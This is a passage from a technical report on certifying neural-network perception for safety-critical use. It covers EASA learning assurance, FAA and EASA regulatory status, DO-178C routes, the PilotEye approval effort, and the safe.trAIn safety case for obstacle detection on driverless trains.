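To stay within the limit, the three modules may share no more than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses. This is a strong assumption, because all three rely on cameras that look at the same track in the same light. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners, which would probably increase independence more than further cameras would. The design lets a false alarm in any one of the six channels stop the train, and the assessment doesn't calculate how often that would happen.

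The argument as it stands doesn't meet the railway standards. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the standard for safety-related railway electronics, allows credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, and a network's errors are systematic. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600 instead. This American standard for autonomous products allows the failure model to include the errors that remain after training.

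Testing the complete system directly would avoid the independence assumption. If a train meets two obstacles a day, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. By the zero-failure rule, the developers would need to test it on 2.5 million independent and representative obstacles without a miss. One train would take 3,400 years to meet that many, so most would have to come from staged scenes or simulation.

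## Aviation: learning assurance and the first applications for approval

Tests alone can't show that a network meets the strictest targets, so its developers also need evidence from how they built it. DO-178C provides little of that evidence for a trained model. EASA addresses this with *learning assurance*, a development process for learned components with its own objectives for data, training and verification.

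EASA worked out the outline with Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds camera systems for aircraft. EASA called their first joint report, published in 2020, a first major step towards defining learning assurance. A second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a public version of its results. Its example is a system that uses a camera and a neural network to look for nearby aircraft, the function that Daedalean was also trying to get approved. One of the first companies to go through the process therefore helped to write it. This kept the process close to a real product, though it would be reassuring to see it work for companies that did not help write it. Cima and colleagues mention successful trials on other aviation applications.

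### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests to the requirements. Learning assurance extends the V to a W. In the first half of the W, developers produce a trained model, which at that point is only a mathematical function on their own computers. In the second half, they turn it into software on the aircraft's computer.

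| Step | What the developers do | Evidence | Gap it is meant to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Work out from the function's requirements what the data must cover | A list of conditions, objects and proportions | No requirement gives the right answer for every image |
| Data management | Collect, label and process images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets | Labelled datasets of known origin | The data are part of the specification, but DO-178C doesn't cover them |
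| Learning process management | Choose the metrics, candidate designs and selection method before training | A plan that an assessor can hold them to | Developers could otherwise pick whichever measure favours their model |
| Training | Train the candidates and compare them on the validation set | One chosen model and a record of the choice | Nobody can justify the parameters one by one |
| Verification of the trained model | Run the chosen model on the test set | An estimate of its errors on new images, and a list of failures for the safety assessment | Nobody can review the model by reading it |
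| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | The installed version and a record of each conversion | The training computer and the aircraft's computer differ |
| Verification on the target hardware | Measure accuracy, running time and memory use | Evidence that the installed version performs as required | Earlier results may not carry over to the new hardware |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check the data and their use against the requirements | Findings on completeness, representativeness and misuse | A mistake in the data can mislead both training and testing |

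Ordinary system engineering covers the two ends of the W, where the requirements come in and where engineers finally verify them.

The rule about separate datasets is easy to break by accident. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on the test set can invalidate the result. Suppose a company trains 20 models that each miss 5% of aircraft, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. The measured miss rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 will probably be around 3.7%. If the company installs that model and reports its score, it understates the true miss rate by about a quarter, even though it made no mistake in any of the measurements. The effect is smaller if the models tend to miss the same aircraft. In the W-shaped process, developers use the validation images to choose a model, and then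 run only that model on the test images.

The second dip of the W deals with errors introduced by converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer, a problem that hardly arises in the first dip. Suppose the trained network and the converted version each miss 200 of 10,000 test aircraft. The miss rate is the same, but 40 of the aircraft that the converted version misses may be ones the original detected. If those 40 are all gliders, the list of failures used in the safety assessment is out of date. The developers therefore have to compare the two versions image by image as well as by their totals.

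The independent data check is probably the most valuable addition, because nothing in DO-178C resembles it. If the requirements call for gliders against snow and the dataset contains none, someone who didn't build the dataset has a good chance of noticing. But the check only compares the data with the requirements, so if nobody thought of snow when writing them, the dataset can pass without it.

Learning assurance thus restores coarse traceability. An assessor can trace a requirement to a set of images and then to a measured error rate, but not to any particular parameter. When a safety target is too strict to demonstrate by testing, the safety argument would have to rely on the rest of the learning assurance process, which is too new to have a service record like DO-178C's.

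The measured rate also applies only while the images in flight resemble those in the test set. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite and rely on runtime monitoring to enforce it, so weaknesses in the monitors also weaken learning assurance. Researchers were still working on methods for several steps of the W-shaped process after it was defined. EASA's project on machine learning application approval, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to assess whether a dataset is complete and representative, and whether a model is robust and generalises to new data.

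### The rules in Europe and the United States

EASA classifies AI applications by people's role in them. In the version EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, Level 0 covers the automation of information with no link to decisions. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The levels are separate from the DALs, which depend on the harm a failure could do, so a traffic detector that alerts the pilot is at Level 1 whatever its DAL.

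EASA set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes the contents as usable objectives but not definitive guidance. It can apply them to a project through a *certification review item*, which records what the applicant has to show. EASA also observes in the paper that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit rules or logic.

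EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. On 5 December, EASA's consultation page still listed it as a proposed issue.

Binding rules are further behind. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, they are meant first for the aviation domains that the EU AI Act identifies, and possibly for others later. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA's responses were still outstanding on 10 September. The proposal contains general standards for systems at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal is meant to apply them to individual domains. Aircraft makers will probably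 need both proposals to know exactly what they have to do.

The FAA set out the American plan in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, dated July 2024. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely without prescribing how engineers should build it. However, it lacks an accepted way to show compliance. It proposes to treat the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new methods, and the software and hardware that run the model as entirely conventional.

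The FAA wants companies to start with low-criticality functions. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the criteria in an *issue paper*, and the final criteria go into special conditions. The FAA planned to draw general position papers from several such projects, starting in early 2026, and to issue formal advisory circulars later, but gave no date for the circulars. It thought that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, which would mean 2027 to 2029. Two newer research reports for the FAA, from June and July 2026, recommend or try out methods but don't set policy.

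Regulators want experience from real projects before they write general rules, but companies want general rules before they pay for a project. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market. Starting with projects still seems better, because rules written in 2020 would have been based on almost no experience, and low-criticality projects limit the harm from a mistake. The drawback is that the first applicants have to negotiate the criteria while they build the product.

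An industry standard could relieve later applicants of some of that work. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that wrote the 2021 gap analysis is preparing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and example use cases are due in June 2027, so early users may have the objectives before the examples. A report on the changes needed for reinforcement learning is due the same month.

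| Document | Date | Covers | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Strategy for learned AI, low criticality first | In use, with criteria agreed for each project |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General AI standards for Levels 1 and 2 | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments |
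| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comment period over, still a proposal |
| EASA's second proposal | To follow | The general standards applied to each domain | Planned |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Due 31 December 2026 | Frozen models from supervised learning | Draft |

### Fitting a small network into DO-178C

An applicant with a low-criticality function may not need to wait for any of this, because Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network can meet every DO-178C objective at DAL D. Their method depends on where the applicant places training in the certification documents.

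In this method, the system engineers train the network and then hand it to the software team as a finished design, whereas the software team normally receives requirements and writes the program. Companies already work this way with control models drawn in graphical tools, and a supplement to DO-178C called DO-331 covers the practice. The written requirements the engineers used to develop the network count as the high-level software requirements. The network counts as the low-level requirements because its arithmetic defines exactly what the code should do.

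Traceability, accuracy and consistency are hard to show for a network's parameters, but DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D. The team then tests the finished software against the high-level requirements in the usual way. In DO-178C's tables on verifying the design, the code and the verification itself, only three objectives apply at this level:

- Confirm that software of different levels stays separate. This doesn't arise if all the software is DAL D, but the owner of a legacy system may well want to put the network on a computer that also runs something more critical.
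- Verify any separate file of data that changes the program's behaviour. The method avoids this by not treating the parameters as such a file.
- Show that the tests cover the high-level requirements, which reviewers can do by reading both.

DO-178C requires little at DAL D because a failure does little harm, and it requires equally little of hand-written code. Assigning a network to this level can therefore be legitimate, even though it makes the network no easier to understand. Testing can also show whether the network meets the DAL D failure target. A sensible applicant would run such a test and check the training data, although the standard requires neither.

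The research group applied the method to a runway sign classifier, a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images, and first showed compliance at DAL D. In 2023, the follow-up paper *Runway Sign Classifier* raised the target to DAL C, where the objectives for low-level requirements do apply and a single network would therefore fail on traceability. The new version uses two redundant networks of dissimilar design and additional controls on the data. It relies on an established rule in ARP4754A, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems, that two independent parts developed to DAL D can together provide a DAL C function.

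The rule was written for conventional equipment, where two teams working separately are reasonably likely to make different mistakes. This is doubtful for networks, because in the experiments on redundant perception described earlier, two networks' errors were far from independent even with different architectures or separate training images.

The pair also can't reduce every kind of error at once. If the system reports a sign when either network detects one, it misses fewer signs but gives more false reports. If it reports a sign only when both networks give the same reading, it misreads fewer signs but misses more. An applicant has to decide which error matters for the hazard, then measure how often both networks make it together. The two-network design is a plausible way to reach DAL C if the applicant has that measurement. Otherwise, the applicant would satisfy the rule's wording while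 relying on independence the networks may not have.

### An argument for a DAL A runway system

At DAL A, neither low criticality nor a second network of modest quality is much help. The FAA and NASA are considering a different approach, in which the applicant argues directly that the product has three *Overarching Properties*. Holloway, whose earlier work set out to uncover the argument implicit in DO-178C, defines them roughly as follows:

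- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the people who need the system actually want, correctly and completely.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the specification says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

A forgotten test routine in a flight computer could violate innocuity even if the computer did everything its specification required. A product is acceptable if it has all three properties. The applicant can choose what evidence to present, which makes this approach attractive for technology that doesn't fit DO-178C.

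Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try this on a hypothetical system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report from July. The system keeps the aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown if, for instance, the pilot has lost consciousness. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit. In each unit, a filter rejects abnormal images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. The flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. An earlier phase of the research used a DAL D example, so this one is a much harder test.

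The network has only about 2,300 parameters, and its developers shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They trained it on 179,327 simulated images of one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. On 26,396 test images, its average squared error was about five times as large at night as in the other conditions. Networks trained on a single daytime condition had night-time errors four to seven times larger than this network's.

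Paul and colleagues trace possible failures from the aircraft down to the network. The aircraft could lose steering or steer incorrectly, and both failures are catastrophic. They can begin with the network giving a wrong answer because of image distortions that were missing from its training, or giving no answer because the filter rejected an unfamiliar image. Rejection is normally the safe choice for a monitor, but if all three units reject their images, the aircraft loses its steering data, which is as catastrophic as receiving wrong data.

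The argument for intent requires that the requirements be complete and that the development data suit the conditions in which the system will operate. One low-level requirement is therefore that the training images include every known, non-malicious variation that could affect the network's output. The argument for correctness requires tests of both the trained model and the version installed on the target computer. The team that qualifies the network must use data that the development team hasn't seen, for much the same reason as in the W-shaped process.

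Innocuity is the hardest of the three, and the FAA's roadmap calls it the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can look for unwanted parts in ordinary code, but nobody can divide a network into wanted and unwanted parts. Paul and colleagues replace this search with a broader condition. Engineers must identify every way the learned component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then control each one through requirements on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. Even a wrong answer to a normal, previously unseen image counts as a failure, although any network can be expected to make some such errors.

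For the runway system, the flight management system must therefore announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This should catch a network that starts to give erratic answers from one camera to the next. It won't catch three networks that make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they share a design and training data and are all processing images of the same dark runway. Waiting ten cycles also delays the announcement. At the researchers' rate of one image per second, the aircraft would run on for ten seconds first, although a real system would presumably work much faster. In the version with no pilot, somebody or something else must be able to respond to the announcement.

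The published requirements also give no tolerance for error when the network computes the aircraft's angle to the runway, so a test can't show whether the network meets them. The training images all came from a camera on the right wing, so the units on the nose and left wing would need their own data.

These are faults in an example that Paul and colleagues invented for research, and a real applicant could correct them. The amount of evidence is a more serious obstacle. In their arguments, Paul and colleagues state what an applicant must show at DAL A but deliberately leave open how to show it. Even if the network had made no unacceptable errors on the test images, and the images had been independent, the result would support only a claim that the error rate is below about one in 8,800 images. They also concede that it is hard to prove that engineers have found every failure condition of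 a real-world system.

The Overarching Properties are still useful because they require an applicant to connect a fact about the network, such as its accuracy at night, to a hazard for the aircraft, and they help an assessor see where that connection is weak. Conventional equipment around the network can follow the existing standards, so the owner of a legacy aircraft could keep most of the approved argument. But although the approach is a good way to organise evidence, nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence it needs for a camera network at DAL A.

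### PilotEye

PilotEye is the most public test of these ideas so far. This camera system for small aircraft uses a neural network to detect traffic that doesn't broadcast its position, such as gliders, drones and birds. Daedalean developed the network, and the American avionics maker Avidyne supplies the computer and the cockpit display. The system warns the pilot but doesn't steer the aircraft. Its assurance level, DAL C, is one level too high for the simple route through DO-178C, so the companies need something like learning assurance.

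According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, covering a list of aircraft models. The FAA leads the project and EASA validates it at the same time, which should spare the companies a second approval later. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* quotes Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, as saying that the regulators want to make sure they agree from the start. But the companies have to satisfy two authorities while both are still working out their methods.

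The design avoids several difficulties. Gouverneur told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company trains the network on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one and then freezes it. Mechanics install any update on the ground after the company has tested it. To cover the system's operating conditions, Daedalean divided the world into regions and flew its own aircraft over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States to collect images. The system also receives signals from aircraft that do broadcast their position. Its performance falls as visibility gets worse, and the company has been working on infrared cameras to help.

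The companies have repeatedly missed their target dates:

| Source | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Daedalean, 2022 | Launch in 2023 |
| AIN, November 2024 | Certification by the end of 2024 |
| AIN, June 2025 | Certification by the end of 2025 |

The first date comes from Daedalean's *The Vision of the Future AI Enhanced Cockpit* (2022), the second from AIN (2024) and the third from AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025). In an earlier year, Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that certification was still the target for that year, but that the system's novelty made this somewhat uncertain.

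Software for certified aircraft normally goes through four audits, which cover planning, development, verification and the final result. By June 2025, after several week-long visits from both regulators, PilotEye had passed two audits, and the third was due to start that summer. If the audits followed the usual order, the regulators had accepted the plans and reviewed the development work, but had not yet judged the verification evidence. Neural networks differ most from ordinary software in verification, so the remaining two audits will probably be harder than the first two.

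Gouverneur was more optimistic and told Scerri that the company now had a certification method and guidance from both regulators. The company did have guidance, but neither regulator had finished a general standard, and a method isn't really proven until it has produced a certificate. In October 2025, AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation.

Destinus, a Dutch maker of drones and other military and civil aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean, and completed the purchase by early January 2026 for about $225 million. According to Aerospace Testing International, Daedalean will continue its civil work, including pilot assistance, but the report doesn't mention a certificate for PilotEye. It says Destinus also plans to work on satellite-free navigation and sensors for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur moved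 to a job running military programmes. Daedalean had already been selling to uncertified military markets, which he described as a good proving ground. A company that can sell the same technology there without waiting for an audit has less reason to hurry through a civil audit.

*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, September 2026) still presented PilotEye as one of three examples of AI coming to general aviation, five years after Avidyne applied for approval. Because the application was the first of its kind, the companies and regulators spent some of that time agreeing on what to check, and later applicants should benefit. But PilotEye's network is frozen, and the system only advises a pilot who is still supposed to look out of the window. If a system like that takes so long, the FAA's hope of having methods for high-criticality functions between 2027 and 2029 looks optimistic.

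## Rail: obstacle detection for trains without drivers

Unlike an aircraft with PilotEye, a driverless train has nobody at the front to look out for obstacles. Much of a railway's other safety work is already automatic. *Interlocking* equipment sets the points and signals so that no two trains get conflicting routes. *Train protection* equipment brakes a train that is speeding or about to pass a red signal. Both are conventional systems, typically built to SIL 4, and keep trains apart whether a person or a computer is driving.

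However, they detect only trains. If a tree falls on the line or a person walks onto it, the railway usually relies on the driver to notice. No earlier safety case quantified how well drivers do this, because railways select, train and supervise their drivers and then assume that they will see obstacles. A company that wants to use a neural network to detect obstacles therefore has no existing requirement to copy, and must work out how well the network has to perform before it can show that the network is good enough.

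### Grades of automation

Railways use a *grade of automation* (GoA) to describe how much of the driving is automatic. The definitions below follow *Safe.trAIn*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

| Grade | Who controls the train | Who watches for obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight alone | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with some automatic help such as brake control | Driver |
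| GoA 2 | Computer between stations; the driver starts the train and works the doors | Driver |
| GoA 3 | Computer; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | Equipment |
| GoA 4 | Computer; no driving staff on board, but a control centre can intervene | Equipment |

Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but only on closed lines that keep people and objects off the track. Nobody yet sells a fully automatic system for open main lines, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the train maker Siemens Mobility's final report on a German research project.

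### A driverless regional train

That project, safe.trAIn, ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and is the most detailed public attempt at a safety case for learned obstacle detection on trains. The partners included Siemens, two Fraunhofer institutes, three TÜV inspection companies and the German standards bodies. They wanted a regional train to detect people on the track and objects heavy enough to injure its passengers in a collision. They reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and found that there was too little practical experience with most of them to determine how to apply them at a given SIL. They therefore kept EN 50129, the railway standard for safety cases, and added methods specific to AI.

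According to Meller and colleagues, a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The project therefore set its target per demand rather than per hour, and allowed the system to miss at most 1% of dangerous obstacles. Its *recall*, the share of real obstacles it detects, must therefore be at least 99%. Meller and colleagues equate this with SIL 2, although 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in IEC 61508.

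A target of missing at most 1% of obstacles is loose enough to test. By the zero-failure rule, detecting 300 independent and representative obstacles without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. One train would take more than 300 years to encounter that many, but they could be staged. Making the staged scenes representative is harder, because a system can detect 99% of obstacles in easy scenes but a much smaller share of people at dusk in the rain.

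*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) favours splitting the operational design domain into many small ones, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. This restores some of the traceability that a network lacks, but it also multiplies the work. If the 1% had to hold separately in each of 50 small domains, the developers would need 15,000 obstacles.

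*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a presentation of the project's results, describes a design that combines detectors that work in different ways. Laser scanners and a camera feed several obstacle detectors, one of which uses no AI. The system also has to find the track, since a person on a platform isn't an obstacle. A neural network marks the track in each camera image, and satellite positioning and a map are used to locate it separately. A fusion program combines all the results, and monitors check the components and the whole system as they run.

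These sensors should fail together less often than those in the camera-only freight train design described earlier, though fog and heavy rain affect laser scanners too. The track detector deserves as much scrutiny as the obstacle detectors, because if it marks the wrong track, the system could correctly detect a person on the train's track but treat them as safely to one side.

### The 22 AI safety concerns

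The safety case draws on five kinds of evidence: a development process adapted to machine learning, the redundancy in the design, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. Engineers present the case in *Goal Structuring Notation*, a type of diagram that breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. Zeller says the five kinds of evidence can compensate for each other's weaknesses. This is reasonable in principle, but nobody has worked out, for example, how much extra monitoring would make up for too few tests.

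A list of *AI safety concerns* guides the argument. Each concern is a property of AI that could make the system less safe, such as inaccurate labels on the training images. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe how to deal with one:

1. Decide whether the concern is relevant to the application.
2. Break it down into goals for that application.
3. Turn each goal into a requirement that the developers either meet or don't.
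4. Collect evidence at each stage of the model's life, and fix whatever falls short.

For the track detector, for example, one person labelling the training images might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure, and the network would then learn from inconsistent examples. The labelling must therefore follow written guidelines, the labellers must pass a test on them, and an inspector must review a set percentage of the labels. The developers also train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately corrupted ones, and the difference in performance must stay below a threshold.

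To check the simulated images, the developers compare the network's performance on real and simulated data, and the difference again has to stay below a threshold. They also compare the network's internal values on the two kinds of image. The performance comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a network that did equally badly on both would pass. Most of the real images show ordinary scenes, so a good match on them doesn't prove that a simulated accident looks like a real one.

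Schnitzer and colleagues leave all the thresholds to a team of experts and acknowledge that the method doesn't estimate the system's probability of causing harm. An assessor could therefore find every concern under control and still not know whether the system misses 1% of obstacles or 5%.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report how the project got on with its list. They identified suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns:

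| What the project relied on | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Checks on the data | Bias; inaccurate labels; unrepresentative data; poor division into training and test sets |
| Tests of the trained model | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documents | Specification of the operational design domain; planning of performance requirements; development records; transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design |
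| Tests of the system and ordinary software practice | Hardware; integration; data met in operation |
| Nothing sufficient | Gap between simulated and real data; corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| An argument that the concern doesn't apply | Concept drift |

*Data drift* is a change over time in the images the system receives, for example when vegetation grows or a camera ages. *Concept drift* is a change in the correct answer for a given image. The project dismissed concept drift because people won't evolve during a train's lifetime, which seems reasonable.

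The four unsolved concerns are more serious than their number suggests, because a person the system misses is most likely to be an unusual case. To deal with such corner cases, the developers would need a way to find them in advance and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes in service, but they had neither. Methods for detecting data drift exist, but the project didn't apply them to the train. Zeller and Schnitzer say the project didn't address uncertainty, although Zeller's presentation describes some uncertainty estimates in the fusion program.

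The gap between simulated and real data also weakens the project's tests. Test runs on a working railway are hard to arrange, so the project tested its system in a *virtual test field*, a simulation that runs the complete perception software through chosen scenarios. Unless someone can show that the simulated images are close enough to real ones, a miss rate measured in simulation is weak evidence of the miss rate on a real railway.

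The list may also have gaps, and Zeller and Schnitzer advise developers to add concerns as they find them. They mention a safety case for pedestrian detection in cars that became huge even though it covered a very restricted domain. Even then, it was not clear that the argument was complete.

### Demonstrated results and plans

The project built a working prototype of the perception software and the virtual test field, and implemented 20 metrics for judging data and models. Siemens Mobility now uses the labelling process outside the project. The TÜV companies assessed the concept behind the safety case. Meller and colleagues say that the project aimed only for technology between the laboratory and the prototype stage, not for a complete safety case or a finished product.

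PROWL, one of the tools that gave informative results, is a monitor for objects outside the operational design domain. In Zeller's examples it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, both outside the domain in that test. It compares objects using features from a large pretrained network, so it is a learned component too.

Another tool measures how much each visual concept matters to a network's answer. For the class "obstacle", a vehicle on the rails and a human on the rails got identical scores. Zeller concludes that the class depends on a context common to both. This matters because a network that relies on the surroundings may miss a person in new surroundings. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores.

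Zeller gives the 1% miss rate as a target but does not report the main result, which is the system's measured miss rate. The project therefore produced a plan for arguing that a driverless train is safe, and tried out many of the tools, but did not show that its own system meets the target.

### Retraining and reassessment

The developers of a train that meets new situations every year will want to retrain its network. *MLOps* is the practice of running the development and operation of a learned component as one continuous cycle. In Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, the safe.trAIn team add safety work to this cycle:

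1. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it by itself on test data.
2. They combine it with the conventional software and test the result in the virtual test field, and then on the train's own hardware.
3. On real track, the new version first runs in shadow mode and only later controls the train.
4. An independent assessor examines the updated safety case, and the operator puts the new version into service if the assessor accepts it.
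5. Monitors on the train look for unfamiliar situations, and the data go back to the developers for the next version.

In this process, every new model version needs a safety assessment before release, however small the change. This rule is right for a network because retraining can alter every parameter. The operator must also judge each version against the rail significance criteria described earlier, including the one on accumulated small changes.

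Zeller and colleagues list as an open question how much of the last assessment the assessor can reuse. If the developers only add training images, the hazard analysis, the operational design domain and the timing tests on the hardware probably still hold, but they have to produce all the accuracy evidence again. If they extend the domain to snow, they also have to reopen the hazard analysis and the data requirements. Software can rerun many of the tests overnight, but reviews and some of the data checks need people. Railway software has traditionally gone months or years between updates because reassessment takes so long.

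The cycle can also use up the test data, because the project's pipeline stores examples the model got wrong for developers to train on. A company that trained on its test scenes after each of four releases a year would need 300 new obstacles each time, or 1,200 a year, to keep supporting the 1% target.

A more basic problem is that the field data depend on the monitors, and the project couldn't show that these reliably detect unfamiliar scenes or drift. As with the obstacle warning described earlier, the operator could have people label a sample of the video. For a first fleet, it would be sensible to collect data continuously but release new versions rarely.

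### How good the system has to be

There are three main proposals for the target: the system should be as good as a human driver, it should meet a fixed SIL, or the total risk should be no greater than before. Thomas and Conrad report that analyses of the question have reached partly different answers.

The human driver is the obvious benchmark, and Zeller describes the 1% target as "overall as good as driver". But drivers are much better at some tasks than others. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) cites an estimate that British passenger drivers wrongly pass only one in 43,000 red signals. Thomas and Conrad cite a study of accidents which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Drivers know where the signals are and get advance warning of them, but obstacles can appear anywhere, often too close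 for the train to stop.

This makes "as good as a driver" hard to turn into a number. Suppose a train would hit 100 obstacles if nobody braked, and the driver avoids 30 of them. If 60 of the 100 appear too late for any train to stop, 40 are avoidable and the driver fails on 10 of those, or 25%. A system that missed 1% of the avoidable obstacles would do much better than the driver. But if 70 appear too late, the driver already avoids every avoidable collision, and a system that missed 1% would do slightly worse. The driver's 30% fits both cases, so a 1% target means little unless the requirement states which obstacles count.

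Assessors like a fixed SIL because they know how to work with one. Thomas and Conrad cite a risk analysis that assigned SIL 1 to the selected driving functions, rising to SIL 3 in exceptional cases. But the SIL depends heavily on how often obstacles appear. With one dangerous obstacle a year, a 1% miss rate gives about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, at the strict end of SIL 1. With two a day, as assumed in the freight train study described earlier, it gives about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, too high for any SIL.

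Comparing the total risk before and after the change is the broadest test. It would count passengers who fall when the train brakes with no obstacle ahead, which Thomas and Conrad include among the harms to avoid. It could also count the risk of journeys people would otherwise make by car. One union safety officer told Hunter and colleagues that closing a line adds risk because passengers drive instead, and that nobody discusses this. A driverless service that kept a rural line open might reduce deaths overall even if it missed slightly more obstacles than a driver. But passengers would get the benefit while people on the track bore the extra risk. Zeller thinks protecting people on the track is probably necessary for the public to accept driverless trains.

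Total risk seems the best basis for the target, with a separate limit for people on the track. Setting both requires better data on how often obstacles appear and how often drivers stop in time. German researchers have measured drivers' perception in simulators, and when Thomas and Conrad wrote, a working group was preparing a specification on human performance, DIN SPEC 91516. Until better data exist, a company that picks the 1% target should treat it as provisional.

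### The view from the cab

Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight British railway professionals, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. The interviewees liked the idea of equipment that helps drivers read signs and signals, such as head-up displays, but they had little wish to remove drivers and didn't think the railway was ready for it. Their reluctance isn't surprising, since the researchers found them through ASLEF, the train drivers' union. Eight interviews are also too few to represent the industry.

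Drivers' descriptions of their job are more informative than their opinions of automation. They spend weeks or months learning a new route and need to know where the signals and level crossings are before they can see them. They also depend on signallers, guards and the people who maintain the line. An obstacle detector replaces only part of this, so a safety case that compares how well the detector and the driver spot obstacles can leave out the driver's other contributions.

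The interviews also help explain why nobody had a figure for the driver. The drivers and route designers mostly judged a line safe if it had run for a long time with few casualties. Investigators' findings lead to small changes in the rules, and designers of a new line follow the rules developed from earlier lines. A learned obstacle detector has no such history, so its developers have to make the case for its safety in advance.

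### Trials and specifications

The main recent trial is AutomatedTrain, a German project involving Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn, the national railway. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* reports that the partners fitted the project's technology to a Mireo regional train and tested whether it could automatically leave the depot, run on the line and park in a depot. Marc Ludwig of Siemens Mobility told Global Railway Review that the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The partners describe their work as groundwork for future approval.

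The trial shows that the parts work together on a real train, which safe.trAIn did not attempt to show, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. A train that misses one dangerous obstacle in 20 could still complete a series of demonstrations, because a demonstration includes few obstacles and its organisers usually know where they are.

The project's first use is also easier than a regional passenger service. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme, says the system is for shunting and for moving trains to and from where they are parked. With the brakes assumed in the earlier examples, a train stops in about 37 m from 25 km/h, compared with almost 600 m from 108 km/h, so the detector can work at short range, where a person fills much more of the image.

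The train doesn't restart by itself after it brakes for an obstacle. It sends the control centre its position, the type of object and what it has done, and a person decides what happens next. Digitale Schiene Deutschland explains that a person can currently judge the situation more reliably and get the train moving sooner. This is a sensible fallback, but it means a person has to respond to every false alarm. If 100 trains each stopped wrongly once a day, the control centre would have to handle a stopped train about every 14 minutes.

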